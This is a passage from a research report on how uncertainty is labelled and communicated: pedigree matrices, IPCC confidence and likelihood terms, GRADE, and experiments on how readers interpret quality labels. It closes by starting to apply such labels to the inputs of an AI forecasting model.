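For a number scored (1,1,1,1,5), the formula gives 3.2, which falls in the lowest of three quality classes, although the average of 1.8 looks good.

The matrix is now the usual way to describe data quality in this field. *A framework for increasing the availability of life cycle inventory data* calls it the de facto method for several databases, including ecoinvent and those of NREL, an American laboratory, and ALCAS, an Australian organisation. The United States Environmental Protection Agency drew on its own earlier version of the matrix for its *Data Quality Assessment Method to Support the Label Program* (2024), which covers low-carbon construction materials. Amini Toosi's encyclopedia entry *Pedigree matrix* (2026) still presents the same five indicators as the standard set.

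Error ranges are much less common than scores. In 2016, Muller and colleagues described ecoinvent as the only database of its kind that systematically included uncertainty, but Qin and colleagues report that only 62.7% of the data on individual processes in version 3.4 had uncertainty values. An analyst running a simulation has to supply ranges for the rest, or the simulation will treat those numbers as exact.

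## Assigning IPCC confidence and likelihood terms

Pedigree scores can widen an error range, but many findings in a policy report have no range. "The river will carry less water in 2060" gives no estimate of the flow, yet a water authority might build a reservoir because of it. IPCC authors use two sets of fixed terms to label the thousands of findings in each assessment, many of which are like this one. Confidence terms, such as "medium confidence", rate how well founded a finding is, and likelihood terms, such as "very likely", stand for ranges of probability.

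*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the rules for choosing a term. A team of authors rates the evidence for a finding and the agreement about it, then decides whether these support a confidence level and, after that, whether they also support a probability. The team explains its reasoning in the chapter.

### Rating evidence and agreement

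Evidence can be limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Theory, measurements, model results and expert judgement all count as evidence. Evidence is usually most robust when several good, independent lines support the same conclusion. Agreement can be low, medium or high, and refers to the whole scientific community, not just the people writing the chapter. Consistent evidence does not guarantee agreement. If three small surveys give the same answer but share a flaw, specialists may still reject that answer.

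The two ratings resemble the data and acceptance columns of the 1992 pedigree matrix. That matrix describes every score, but Mastrandrea and colleagues describe only robust evidence, so each team has to decide what counts as medium.

Author teams, like pedigree workshops, can converge too quickly, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each member write down an assessment before the discussion starts. They also warn that authors may stay too close to the figure in the previous report.

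The pair of ratings determines what the team may do next:

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Confidence or probability if possible | Confidence or probability if possible | Confidence or probability |
| Medium agreement | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | Confidence or probability if possible |
| Low agreement | Evidence and agreement terms only | No explicit rule | Confidence or probability if possible |

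A team that cannot give a confidence level or a probability reports the evidence and agreement terms instead, such as "limited evidence, medium agreement". Three combinations of these terms have no rule. One of them, medium evidence with medium agreement, is presumably among the most common, and authors usually assign it medium confidence.

### The two scales

Confidence has five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. It rises with evidence and agreement, but no fixed rule converts these into a level, so two teams could assign different levels to the same combination. Mastrandrea and colleagues want authors to present findings with low or very low confidence only on matters of major concern, and to explain why they are presenting them. If the evidence is overwhelming, authors can state the finding as fact, without a confidence label.

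The likelihood scale has seven standard terms and three extra ones, marked here with an asterisk:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | more than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

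The ranges overlap, so anything virtually certain is also likely, and a reader who sees only "likely" cannot rule out a probability of 95%. The boundaries are deliberately fuzzy. When authors know enough to give a narrower range, such as 90–95%, or a full distribution, they should give that instead of the term.

Authors can take a probability from statistics, model runs or a survey of experts. The word "likely" does not show which source they used, so a reader has to check the traceable account, the passage in the chapter where the authors describe the evidence and agreement behind the finding. The account may also explain how they reconciled conflicting lines of evidence and which assumptions the finding depends on. Each key finding in a chapter's summary should refer to the section that contains its account.

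### Matching the wording to what is known

Mastrandrea and colleagues distinguish six cases, according to how much is known about a quantity:

| Case | What is known | Label | What to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The quantity is ambiguous, or the processes behind it are poorly known or impossible to measure | Evidence and agreement terms, never a confidence level | What governs it and, if it could go either way, what would lead to each outcome |
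| B | Its direction, but not its size | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement terms | Why the opposite change is not expected |
| C | Its order of magnitude | As in case B | The assumptions, with a separate confidence level for any that matter a lot |
| D | A range | Likelihood or probability if possible, otherwise confidence | What sets the ends of the range, and how far the result depends on the structure of the models |
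| E | The probability of an event or outcome | Likelihood. Confidence should be high or very high, and can then go unstated | The assumptions, the role of model structure and, if useful, the chances of other outcomes |
| F | A full probability distribution | A graph or percentiles, with confidence as in case E | The method, the assumptions and the extremes |

The label on the river's flow can change as knowledge grows. Suppose two studies of neighbouring rivers have found less snow in the mountains that feed them. Hydrologists who know the region all expect this river's flow to fall, but nobody has worked out by how much. This is case B, with limited evidence and high agreement. The authors might write that average flow will be lower in 2060 than today (medium confidence), and explain in the account why they don't expect extra rain to make up for the lost snow.

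A few years later, three groups model the river and get flows of between 24 and 36 cubic metres per second. All three used the same rainfall projections, so the authors can't say how likely the true value is to lie outside the range. This is now case D, so they print "24 to 36 cubic metres per second (medium confidence)". In a good account, they would briefly explain that the three models share these projections and that none includes changes in irrigation, so the range is probably too narrow.

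Reaching case F might take another decade. By then many models with different rainfall projections have reproduced fifty years of gauge readings, and the authors can give a median flow of 29, with a 5% chance of a flow below 22 and a 5% chance of one above 37. They don't have to state their confidence, because case F requires it to be high. A reservoir planner probably cares most about the 22, which neither of the earlier labels could have provided.

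The guess of 30 ±10% that a hydrologist gave in a meeting fits the scheme less well. Case D accepts ranges from expert judgement, so authors could print "27 to 33 (very low confidence)". That label would be accurate, but they would need a special reason to present the finding, and most would leave it out. Omitting it is sensible in a summary for ministers but not in a model's list of inputs, because the model can't run without a value for 2060, and somebody has to label that value.

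### Confidence, ignorance and conditions

Authors can have low confidence in both a statement and its opposite, because confidence is not a probability. The probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to 1, so if one is low the other must be high. But if hardly anyone has studied a river, authors should have low confidence that its flow will fall and also low confidence that it won't. "Low confidence" therefore doesn't mean "probably false".

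"About as likely as not" means a probability between 33% and 66%, so authors must not use it to express ignorance. Ruling out both 10% and 90% takes knowledge, such as knowing that a coin is fair. If authors have no idea whether the flow will rise or fall, they should give the evidence and agreement terms instead. Otherwise somebody may later enter 50% in a calculation as if it were an estimate.

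Authors should also rate a conditional finding separately from its condition. They might have high confidence that summer flow would fall sharply if the glacier above the river disappeared, but think it unlikely that the glacier will disappear by 2060. Reporting only the high confidence would make the loss of water sound expected, while giving the combined statement a low rating would hide how well the consequences are understood. Planners need both ratings when a disaster is improbable but well understood.

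Likelihoods can at least be multiplied. If an outcome is very likely given a condition, and the condition is unlikely, the probability that both happen is between 0 and 33%. In a chain of three steps, each of them likely given the one before, the probability of the whole chain could be as low as

0.66³ = 0.29,

so a story made up entirely of likely steps may itself be unlikely. There is no such arithmetic for confidence levels.

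### How the guidance developed

In the IPCC's early assessments, each author chose how to describe uncertainty. Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first common guidance in 2000, for the third assessment. The guidance for the fourth assessment, in 2005, attached odds to confidence levels, so that high confidence meant about an 8 out of 10 chance of being correct. This made confidence hard to tell apart from likelihood.

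The IPCC's three working groups also favored different terms. Working Group I, which covers physical science, used likelihood terms more than the others, partly because climate models produce numbers that authors can turn into probabilities. Working Group II, on the impacts of climate change, relied more on confidence terms. Working Group III, on reducing emissions, used only evidence and agreement terms in the fourth assessment.

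In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by national science academies, reviewed the IPCC after errors were found in its 2007 assessment, including a false claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The council criticised the two numerical scales as confusing and wanted authors to show how they had arrived at their ratings. Mastrandrea and colleagues removed the odds from the confidence scale and made the traceable account a standard requirement.

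The sixth assessment, completed in 2023, kept the 2010 rules. According to *Confident, likely, or both?* (Janzwood 2020), the IPCC did this to keep the reports consistent with those of the fifth assessment. The IPCC volume on impacts used one diagram to explain the framework for both assessments.

Work on the seventh assessment is under way, and its final report is due in late 2029. The IPCC (2025) listed twelve topics that cut across the working groups, but uncertainty language was not one of them. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), written for workshops in Reading that February, still cited the 2010 note as the source for confidence ratings. The IPCC (2026) expected the workshops to produce guidance for authors. Experts reviewed the IPCC's first draft on physical science from August to October 2026, and its authors probably still used the 2010 note.

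### How authors use the terms

*Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) counted 1,979 confidence terms and 1,212 likelihood terms in the fifth assessment's volume on physical science. In that volume's summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were low or medium, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely", which are among the weaker terms. The strongest terms made up at most 8% in the summaries and in the main text of the chapters.

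Herrando-Pérez and colleagues call this tone remarkably conservative, given how strongly scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. But the counts don't show that authors understate what they know, because the consensus concerns one central finding, while most of the labels belong to more specific findings, such as those about rainfall in a particular region. The best-established findings may also have no label to count. In the fourth assessment, for instance, authors called the warming of the climate "unequivocal" without adding a confidence or likelihood term.

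Janzwood counted terms in three special reports, on 1.5 degrees of warming (2018), land (2019), and the oceans and ice (2019), and interviewed 14 people involved in the two 2019 reports. The summaries for policymakers of the 2019 reports had about 11 terms a page, compared with an average of 4.3 in the fourth assessment. Confidence terms made up 79% of the terms in the summary on 1.5 degrees, 94% in the one on land and 98.5% in the one on oceans and ice. Evidence and agreement terms were still common in the chapters but made up no more than 1.5% of the terms in any of the three summaries.

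Most of the authors interviewed treated the step from evidence and agreement to confidence as a formula. It gives medium confidence both for limited evidence with high agreement and for medium evidence with medium agreement, so it loses information in the same way as averaging pedigree scores. In a young field where everyone has copied one early estimate, "limited evidence, high agreement" is a useful warning, and replacing it with "medium confidence" removes that warning. Anyone labelling numbers in such a field should report both the evidence and agreement terms, even if they also give a confidence level.

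The summaries left out most of the chapters' low-confidence findings. Authors told Janzwood that space was short and that governments would ask why they were being told about findings nobody was sure of. These are fair reasons, but someone who reads only the summary gets the impression that the field has few weak spots. Authors also often merged several findings from a chapter into a broader one with a single new label. One author said the team had taken care to keep the link to the underlying evidence visible, which matters because the original labels no longer appear.

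Some of the inconsistency came from haste. Most authors do this work unpaid, on top of their jobs, and some added the terms after they had written the text. One had been encouraged to end every section with a sentence containing one of the terms. Others accidentally used "likely" in its everyday sense, without meaning to state a probability. This seems to have happened in a sentence in the land report about changes that farming would "likely" need. Janzwood suggests giving an extra review editor the job of checking the terms.

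### When a likelihood has only medium confidence

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report described it as likely to be between 1.5 and 4.5 °C (high confidence), extremely unlikely to be below 1 °C (high confidence) and very unlikely to be above 6 °C (medium confidence). Researchers have argued ever since about what "medium confidence" adds to "very unlikely".

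In cases E and F of the 2010 note, confidence should be high or very high, so a likelihood printed alone implies at least high confidence. But case D allows a likelihood for a range without setting a minimum confidence level, and authors do attach medium confidence to likelihoods.

Wüthrich (2016), in *Conceptualizing uncertainty*, finds serious conceptual problems even in a charitable interpretation of the framework. According to Janzwood, Wüthrich identified two ways authors understand the scales. Some treat them as interchangeable measures of how far to trust a finding, using likelihood when the evidence is numerical and confidence when it is not. Others use likelihood for the probability a study or model produced, and confidence for their own judgement of the finding. Most of Janzwood's interviewees took the second approach.

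Suppose sea ice shrinks in 95% of a model's runs, but the authors think the model is crude. If they treat the likelihood and confidence scales as interchangeable, they might lower "very likely" to "likely" and give no confidence level. If they keep the scales separate, they would write "very likely (medium confidence)". If they mix the two approaches and write "likely (medium confidence)", they may count the same doubt twice, as an analyst can by adding pedigree scores to a range that already allows for them. This may well happen, since Kause (2022) found that IPCC authors give wider intervals when a likelihood comes with medium confidence.

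One team that Janzwood interviewed avoided the problem by leaving out likelihood. It had numerical projections for glaciers, but the models were fairly simple, so it gave the result medium confidence and no probability. The author who described this admitted that the team had not done so consistently and wasn't sure whether it should.

Janzwood proposes making the separation official. Authors would name the study or model behind each likelihood and use likelihood only if they had high confidence in that model. They would then add a confidence level for the finding itself. This seems the easiest fix to adopt, although one interviewee thought using both scales in one sentence would mostly confuse people.

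The labels for climate sensitivity also raise a logical problem. The finding that the value is likely between 1.5 and 4.5 °C has high confidence. It implies at most a 34% chance that the value lies outside that range, and so at most a 34% chance that it is above 6 °C. Yet the direct statement about values above 6 °C has only medium confidence. If confidence belongs to the outcome, "above 6 °C" would have both high and medium confidence, which is a contradiction.

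Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Brian Hill proposed a solution in 2018, which is to attach confidence to the probability statement. Authors can then have high confidence that the chance of more than 6 °C is at most a third, and medium confidence that it is at most a tenth. In their model, authors sort the possible probability distributions into groups, from M₀, the most plausible, through M₁ and M₂ to the least plausible. Each level of confidence uses all the groups up to a certain point:

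L₀ = M₀, L₁ = M₀ ∪ M₁, L₂ = M₀ ∪ M₁ ∪ M₂, and so on.

The probability range at each level runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives the outcome. Suppose M₀ contains two distributions, which give probabilities of 1% and 9% for more than 6 °C, and M₁ contains these and three more, which give 4%, 15% and 30%. If L₀ stands for medium confidence and L₁ for high, the outcome is very unlikely (1–9%) with medium confidence and unlikely (1–30%) with high confidence.

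*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a later critique, discusses where the distributions would come from. If authors take them from published studies, most will reflect only part of the evidence, such as ancient climates or recent warming. None represents anyone's overall view, so combining them makes more sense than ranking them. If each distribution has to reflect all the evidence, hardly any exist. Even for climate sensitivity, one of the first serious attempts to combine all the evidence came in 2020, and most quantities have had far less attention. Nobody has worked out a principled way to rank such distributions either.

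These objections are convincing against the full procedure, but authors can use its central idea without it. They only have to decide how wide a range they would need to have high confidence in it, and print that range beside the narrower one. But authors can always raise their confidence by widening the range, since anyone can have very high confidence that a probability is between 0 and 100%. Such a confidence level therefore shows how good the evidence is only when read together with the range.

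Katharine Mach, who co-wrote the 2010 note, and colleagues suggested a more radical change in 2017. As Herrando-Pérez and colleagues describe it, five categories of scientific understanding (limited, emerging, medium, divergent and robust) would replace the confidence scale, while the likelihood scale would stay as it is. The categories are not a ranking. "Divergent" would be an improvement because it separates a dispute among well-informed specialists from a lack of evidence, whereas both may come out as low or medium confidence on the present scale.

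Mach and colleagues also preferred to print only the likelihood when there is one. The history of climate sensitivity estimates is a good argument against this. The first, second, third and fifth assessments all gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, although there was far more research behind it in 2013 than in 1990. A likelihood alone would not have shown that change.

The sixth assessment did not settle the matter. It gave climate sensitivity as very likely between 2 and 5 °C, but with only medium confidence in the upper end. Harris's doctoral thesis, *Conceptualizing uncertainty* (2021), still treats ambiguity as the framework's main problem. Until the IPCC resolves it, anyone who borrows the two scales should state whether the confidence refers to the model, the probability range or the finding.

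### Confidence ratings in medicine and intelligence

Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026) wrote *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* with Michael Mastrandrea, the lead author of the 2010 note. They argue that the confidence level often depends on expert judgement rather than on a process others could repeat. They propose basing it on systematic reviews, which search for and assess all the studies of a question by a published method. Miersch and Minx had already looked to medicine for a model in *Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports*.

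GRADE, the system that many medical bodies use, rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons, which IPCC's background material lists as risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. Readers can therefore see why a GRADE rating is low, but they can't tell this from the word "low" in an IPCC summary. GRADE needs a body of studies, though, so it would do little to distinguish between guesses about the future. Intelligence analysts more often face questions without such studies. The American standard for these analysts, Intelligence Community Directive 203, has seven bands of probability that do not overlap, and "likely" means 55–80%, compared with 66–100% at the IPCC. It also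 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. This prevents phrases like "very unlikely (medium confidence)", though analysts still have to explain what their confidence is about.

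## What readers make of confidence terms and quality labels

The choice between "likely" and "very likely" matters only if readers can tell the two apart, and a low quality grade helps only if it makes readers trust the number less. Psychologists have tested several kinds of label by showing people a sentence or a short summary and asking what they make of it. Most of these experiments used claims about the climate or COVID-19.

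### Whether readers take likelihood terms at their defined values

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) had people read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and put numbers on the likelihood terms. The answers differed significantly from the IPCC's definitions, even when readers had access to those definitions.

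*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises the results of a much larger, later survey, with 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight IPCC sentences and estimated the probability that each was meant to express. One group could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, while the other saw the range inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

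The table below gives the share of estimates that fell within the IPCC's range. For comparison, the last column gives the share expected if people picked numbers at random between 0 and 100.

| Term | IPCC range | Definitions in a table | Range in the sentence | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 16% | 32% | 10% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 37% | 43% | 33% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 38% | 48% | 34% |
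| Very likely | 90–100% | 19% | 37% | 10% |

In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the authors intended. According to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014), the public's average estimate for "very unlikely" was 41%. When people had only the table of definitions to help them, their estimates fell within the ranges for "likely" and "unlikely" hardly more often than random numbers would. Their estimates leaned towards the middle, so they probably weren't answering at random, but the table clearly did little to correct them.

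Printing the range beside the term raised the average match from 27% to 40% and roughly doubled it for the two extreme terms. It also made people's interpretations more similar across languages. There seems to be no good reason for a report not to adopt this easy improvement.

Even so, 60% of the estimates fell outside the range stated in the sentence. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma, of the news site SciDev.Net, that some people's own views of the event may have influenced their estimates, although the researchers had stressed that they were not asking for opinions. If so, some estimates fell outside the range because people disbelieved the sentence, and clearer wording can't remove that disbelief.

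Another approach is to change the definitions to fit the readers. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, derived new ranges from what Americans in the survey meant by the same four terms in daily life. When they checked these ranges against the Australian and British answers, about 40% of the estimates matched, compared with 26% for the IPCC's ranges.

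Some of that gain is automatic, because the IPCC's ranges for the extreme terms are narrow and a wider range includes more answers. A range of 0 to 100% would match every estimate and be useless. New definitions would also make "very likely" mean different things in old and new reports. Printing the number achieves about as much without either problem.

Budescu recommends giving a word and a numerical range together, with default ranges that don't overlap, and letting authors print a narrower range when they know enough. If "likely" meant 60–85% by default, for instance, an author could write "likely (65–75%)". This last suggestion is worth copying whatever definitions a report uses, because a reader who misunderstands the word still has the number.

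### Whether readers separate confidence from likelihood

A likelihood term expresses doubt about the finding itself, while a confidence term expresses doubt about the evidence behind it. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) calls these direct and indirect uncertainty. In a criminal trial, uncertainty about whether the accused is guilty is direct, and doubt about whether a witness is credible is indirect. In NUSAP, the spread covers direct uncertainty and the pedigree covers indirect.

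People easily mistake a label for the strength of the evidence for a measure of the size of the effect. The International Agency for Research on Cancer puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "carcinogenic to humans", because it judges the evidence of a link with cancer to be equally strong for both. The category does not measure how much cancer each one causes. A reader who takes it as a measure of danger will wrongly conclude that eating processed meat is as dangerous as smoking.

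People who write IPCC reports should be more likely than other readers to keep the confidence and likelihood scales separate. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed experts contributing to the sixth assessment and its special reports. In 2018, 346 of them opened the questionnaire, though many skipped questions. Respondents gave a lower and an upper probability for "likely" and for "very unlikely", each combined once with high confidence and once with medium confidence.

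The IPCC's probability range for each likelihood term is the same at every confidence level, so the confidence level should not change how experts interpret the term. When confidence was high, 50% of the experts' intervals for "likely" fell within the IPCC's range, but only 18% did when confidence was medium. For "very unlikely", the share fell from 42% to 20%. The experts moved both ends of their intervals towards 50% when confidence was medium, so they were using the confidence level to adjust the probability.

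It is sensible for readers to discount a probability that comes from a crude model, since someone deciding whether to build a sea wall needs a single degree of belief. But if the author has already weakened the likelihood term for the same reason, the reader discounts the finding a second time, without being able to tell from the sentence.

In the same survey, 81% of physical scientists said they always or very frequently followed the IPCC's guidance on confidence, compared with 53% of social scientists and 50% of engineers. Only 16 physical scientists and 26 engineers answered that question, so the true gap could easily be smaller or larger. Earth scientists' intervals matched the definitions more often than social scientists' did. One respondent complained of having to force findings about human choices and values into the confidence terms.

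Experts in every discipline applied the rules for assigning confidence loosely. When evidence and agreement are both low, the guidance allows only the evidence and agreement terms, but just 12% of the experts declined to give a confidence level. A reader who knows the rules may still misread a label if its author did not follow them.

There is less evidence about the general public. Kause and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that a confidence level can change how likely people think a climate event is. Likelihood terms may also change how confident people think scientists are. A news report, *How the UN's language around climate change risks is 'eroding' public trust* (2025), describes a University of Essex study of more than 4,000 UK residents, in which certain words used by the IPCC made people think that scientists were divided. The IPCC expresses agreement among scientists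 through the confidence rating, not the likelihood term.

Readers also confuse the quality of evidence with the margin of error. Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, ran two trials using summaries of a study on whether wearing glasses protects against COVID-19. Some summaries described the certainty of the evidence in plain language, some in the standard wording of the medical rating system GRADE, and some not at all. Half of each kind included a margin of error.

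The researchers analysed answers from 543 Americans and 452 Norwegians. They asked how sure one could be about the effect of glasses, and counted "mixed but more unsure than sure" as the correct answer out of four. The table gives the percentage who chose it:

| Description of certainty | US, no margin | US, with margin | Norway, no margin | Norway, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 22 | 43 | 46 |
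| Plain language | 37 | 28 | 53 | 37 |
| GRADE wording | 33 | 22 | 42 | 48 |

Plain language helped, although the Norwegian gain of ten points could be due to chance. Adding the margin of error removed much or all of that gain, because more people chose "very unsure". They seem to have taken the margin as another reason to doubt the evidence. Of the people who saw the margin, 73% failed a question about what it meant.

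Erring towards "very unsure" may be the lesser mistake in a report meant to stop readers relying on weak numbers. In the American trial, 36% of people who saw neither a margin nor a description of certainty said they were likely to wear or recommend glasses during a surge of cases. Showing a margin with either of the two descriptions lowered that share by about 21 percentage points. People who saw both judged the evidence correctly only slightly more often than people who saw neither.

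### Whether a low rating reduces trust

Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, tested quality labels directly. They showed Americans a graphic in which eye protection cut the chance of COVID-19 infection or transmission from 16% to 5.5%. In one experiment, with 1,191 participants, the graphic rated the quality of the evidence as low, rated it as high, or gave no rating. Participants then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were:

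| | Rated low | No rating | Rated high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the information | 4.07 | 4.48 | 4.68 |
| How effective eye protection seemed | 4.11 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| Intention to wear it in busy places | 3.48 | 3.55 | 3.72 |

A low rating reduced trust and made eye protection seem less effective, even though the graphic showed the same percentages. The second effect may be reasonable, since someone who doubts the study behind a surprisingly large benefit should expect the true benefit to be smaller. The differences in intention were small enough to be due to chance. An earlier experiment with 949 people, which compared only low and high ratings, did find a difference in intention (3.47 against 3.85).

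A low rating reduced trust modestly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with no rating. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 40% of people who saw the low rating still trusted the information more than the typical person who saw none. A low rating therefore can't be relied on to stop readers using a number.

Readers with more training may respond more strongly. In the earlier experiment, the rating made a bigger difference to people who were good with numbers. Schneider and colleagues also cite research showing that expert panels writing clinical guidelines were more likely to make strong recommendations when the evidence was of high quality. But these panels work with such ratings regularly, unlike most readers of a policy report.

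The experiment with 949 people also compared the words "quality" and "certainty". GRADE used to rate the "quality" of evidence and now prefers "certainty", which sounds less like criticism of the researchers. The choice of word made no difference to trust, but people found "quality" slightly easier to understand. "Quality" may also be the safer label for a number, since "low certainty" sounds like a low probability.

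### How readers treat a number with no label

Schneider and colleagues conclude that people treat unrated evidence as if it were of high quality, but their figures support a slightly weaker claim. Average trust in the unrated version was about two thirds of the way from trust in the version rated low to trust in the version rated high. The difference between unrated and high could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a difference about as large as the one between unrated and low.

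Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022) ran three experiments with a total of 6,489 UK residents, reported in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*. Participants read an estimate of how many people in every hundred with a positive COVID-19 test would die. In the first experiment, they trusted the figure less and were less willing to base decisions on it when warned that the quality of the evidence was uncertain because experts disagreed or data were lacking. In the other two, rating the evidence as high quality made little difference compared with giving no rating.

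Some participants in the second and third experiments read that the quality of the evidence "could be high or could be low". This wording reduced their willingness to use the figure about as much as a low rating did. It also reduced their trust, though the drop was not statistically significant in the third experiment.

The sentence contained no information about the figure's quality, so people who saw only the figure knew just as much about it. The most likely explanation is that people hadn't thought about quality until something prompted them. An analyst who has no time to score a number can therefore write "quality not assessed" beside it, and readers will probably be more careful with it than with an unlabelled number.

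In the third experiment, explaining why the quality was rated low made no detectable difference to readers' trust. Readers who saw only the low rating trusted the figure about as much as readers who also learned that experts disagreed or that data were lacking. The reason is still worth printing, because anyone who wants to improve the number or challenge the rating needs it, but it should come after the rating, where a hurried reader can skip it.

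All these participants saw a single number. A report with a hundred numbers, of which ten carry a warning, might affect readers differently. They could assume that somebody had checked the other ninety. Schneider and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that readers who expect a rating could become suspicious of a number without one. Labelling every number that matters, including the well-founded ones, avoids both problems.

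### Wide ranges and cautious words

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) suggests that a wide error range, or a word like "estimated", does not warn readers well enough without a quality label. It reports four online experiments with 4,249 participants and a fifth on the BBC News website.

In the first of four online experiments, 1,122 people read a number about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw the number alone, some saw it with a range, and some read that there was some uncertainty and that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the number was 4.5 for the number alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the statement. Across all four experiments, the range reduced trust by 0.15 standard deviations and the statement by 0.55.

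This is the opposite of what one would expect from information alone, since the range is more precise than a remark that the number could be higher or lower. The precision may reassure people. Even if someone made up both ends, a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed looks carefully measured.

In the second experiment, halving the width of the range for some people and doubling it for others did not detectably change how uncertain they found the number. The ranges were all fairly narrow, at most about 10% either way, and readers had nothing to compare them with. A range spanning a factor of ten might well have alarmed them. Still, when life cycle analysts convert pedigree scores into wider ranges, they improve the calculation, but the result suggests that readers may not take the extra width as a sign of poor data.

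Cautious words had even less effect. People who read that unemployment had fallen by "an estimated 116,000" found the figure no more uncertain than people who read that it had fallen by 116,000. Adding "around" made no detectable difference either. Both words are so common that readers probably no longer notice them.

The BBC experiment used a live article on the British labour market. In one version, unemployment had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The 1,531 readers who answered the questions found this figure slightly more uncertain than 3.9% alone, but trusted it just as much.

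Authors often worry that admitting doubt will damage their reputation. In the online experiments, a range had practically no effect on trust in the people who produced the number, and the statement had a small effect (0.21 standard deviations). *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* likewise reports that even bold statements of uncertainty generally had little or no effect on trust in a medical tool's numbers or the source of its data. It concludes that developers who want readers to discount weak evidence may have to call its quality "low" explicitly.

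Forecasts may be different. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes a study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. That loss of trust is worth accepting if the alternative is a precise number that turns out to be wrong, but authors should not assume that stating uncertainty will leave trust unchanged.

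### Wording a label for ordinary readers

These results count against NUSAP's compact notation. Writing the forecast of the river's flow in 2060 as 30 m³/s ±10% [0.2] puts a precise-looking range first and the warning last, in a form few readers will recognise. Some may take 0.2 for a probability or a second error range. A table could instead print "30 m³/s (low-quality evidence: a guess needed to run the model)" and keep the spread, the grade and the pedigree in a column for people who will calculate with them.

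The ±10% should probably stay out of the main text, since it has no more basis than the 30 and could make the guess look measured. For a number with a sound range, such as last year's flow, the text can give both the range and the words "high-quality evidence". The word "evidence" is needed because readers could easily take "high confidence" or "high" alone to describe the flow or its probability.

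This advice is an extrapolation. None of the experiments tested NUSAP notation, pedigree scores or numerical grades on lay readers, and none used claims about AI. In most of them, participants saw a single claim on a familiar subject and answered questions about trust immediately afterwards.

A direct test would be cheap. Researchers could show four groups the same two numbers, one measured and one guessed, with no label, with spreads only, with spreads and grades, or with written labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need

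n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.25² ≈ 250 people,

or about 1,000 in total. The main result should be the gap between a reader's trust in the measured number and the same reader's trust in the guess. A label that lowers trust in both numbers equally has only made people more suspicious, whereas a good label widens the gap. Comparing how much the labels change that gap from one group to another would take a larger sample, unless people rate the two numbers fairly consistently.

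## Labelling the parameters of an AI scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. A quantitative model released with it estimated when AI would be able to replace an AI company's programmers. The group has since written a successor, the AI Futures Model, which anyone can run online with their own input values. The model's inputs range from measured trends to guesses, which makes it a good case for trying out quality labels.

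### From inputs to dates

The model tracks effective compute, the amount of calculation used to train the leading AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the training software. Companies raise the amount by buying chips and the efficiency by doing research. The speed of research depends on coding labour, the computing power available for experiments, and the researchers' skill at choosing experiments. As effective compute grows, AI does more of the coding and later helps to choose the experiments, so research speeds up and effective compute grows faster. At a certain threshold, AI in the model becomes an automated coder, meaning that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The authors run the model many times with values drawn from each author's distributions, then adjust the resulting dates for whatever they think it leaves out.

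Nobody knows where the threshold is. The August 2026 version of the AI Futures Project's model sets it in three ways, by extrapolating either the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, or the leading AI company's revenue. The project gives most weight to the speed-up of programmers. The example here uses task length, which is easier to measure and was the basis of the model's first version.

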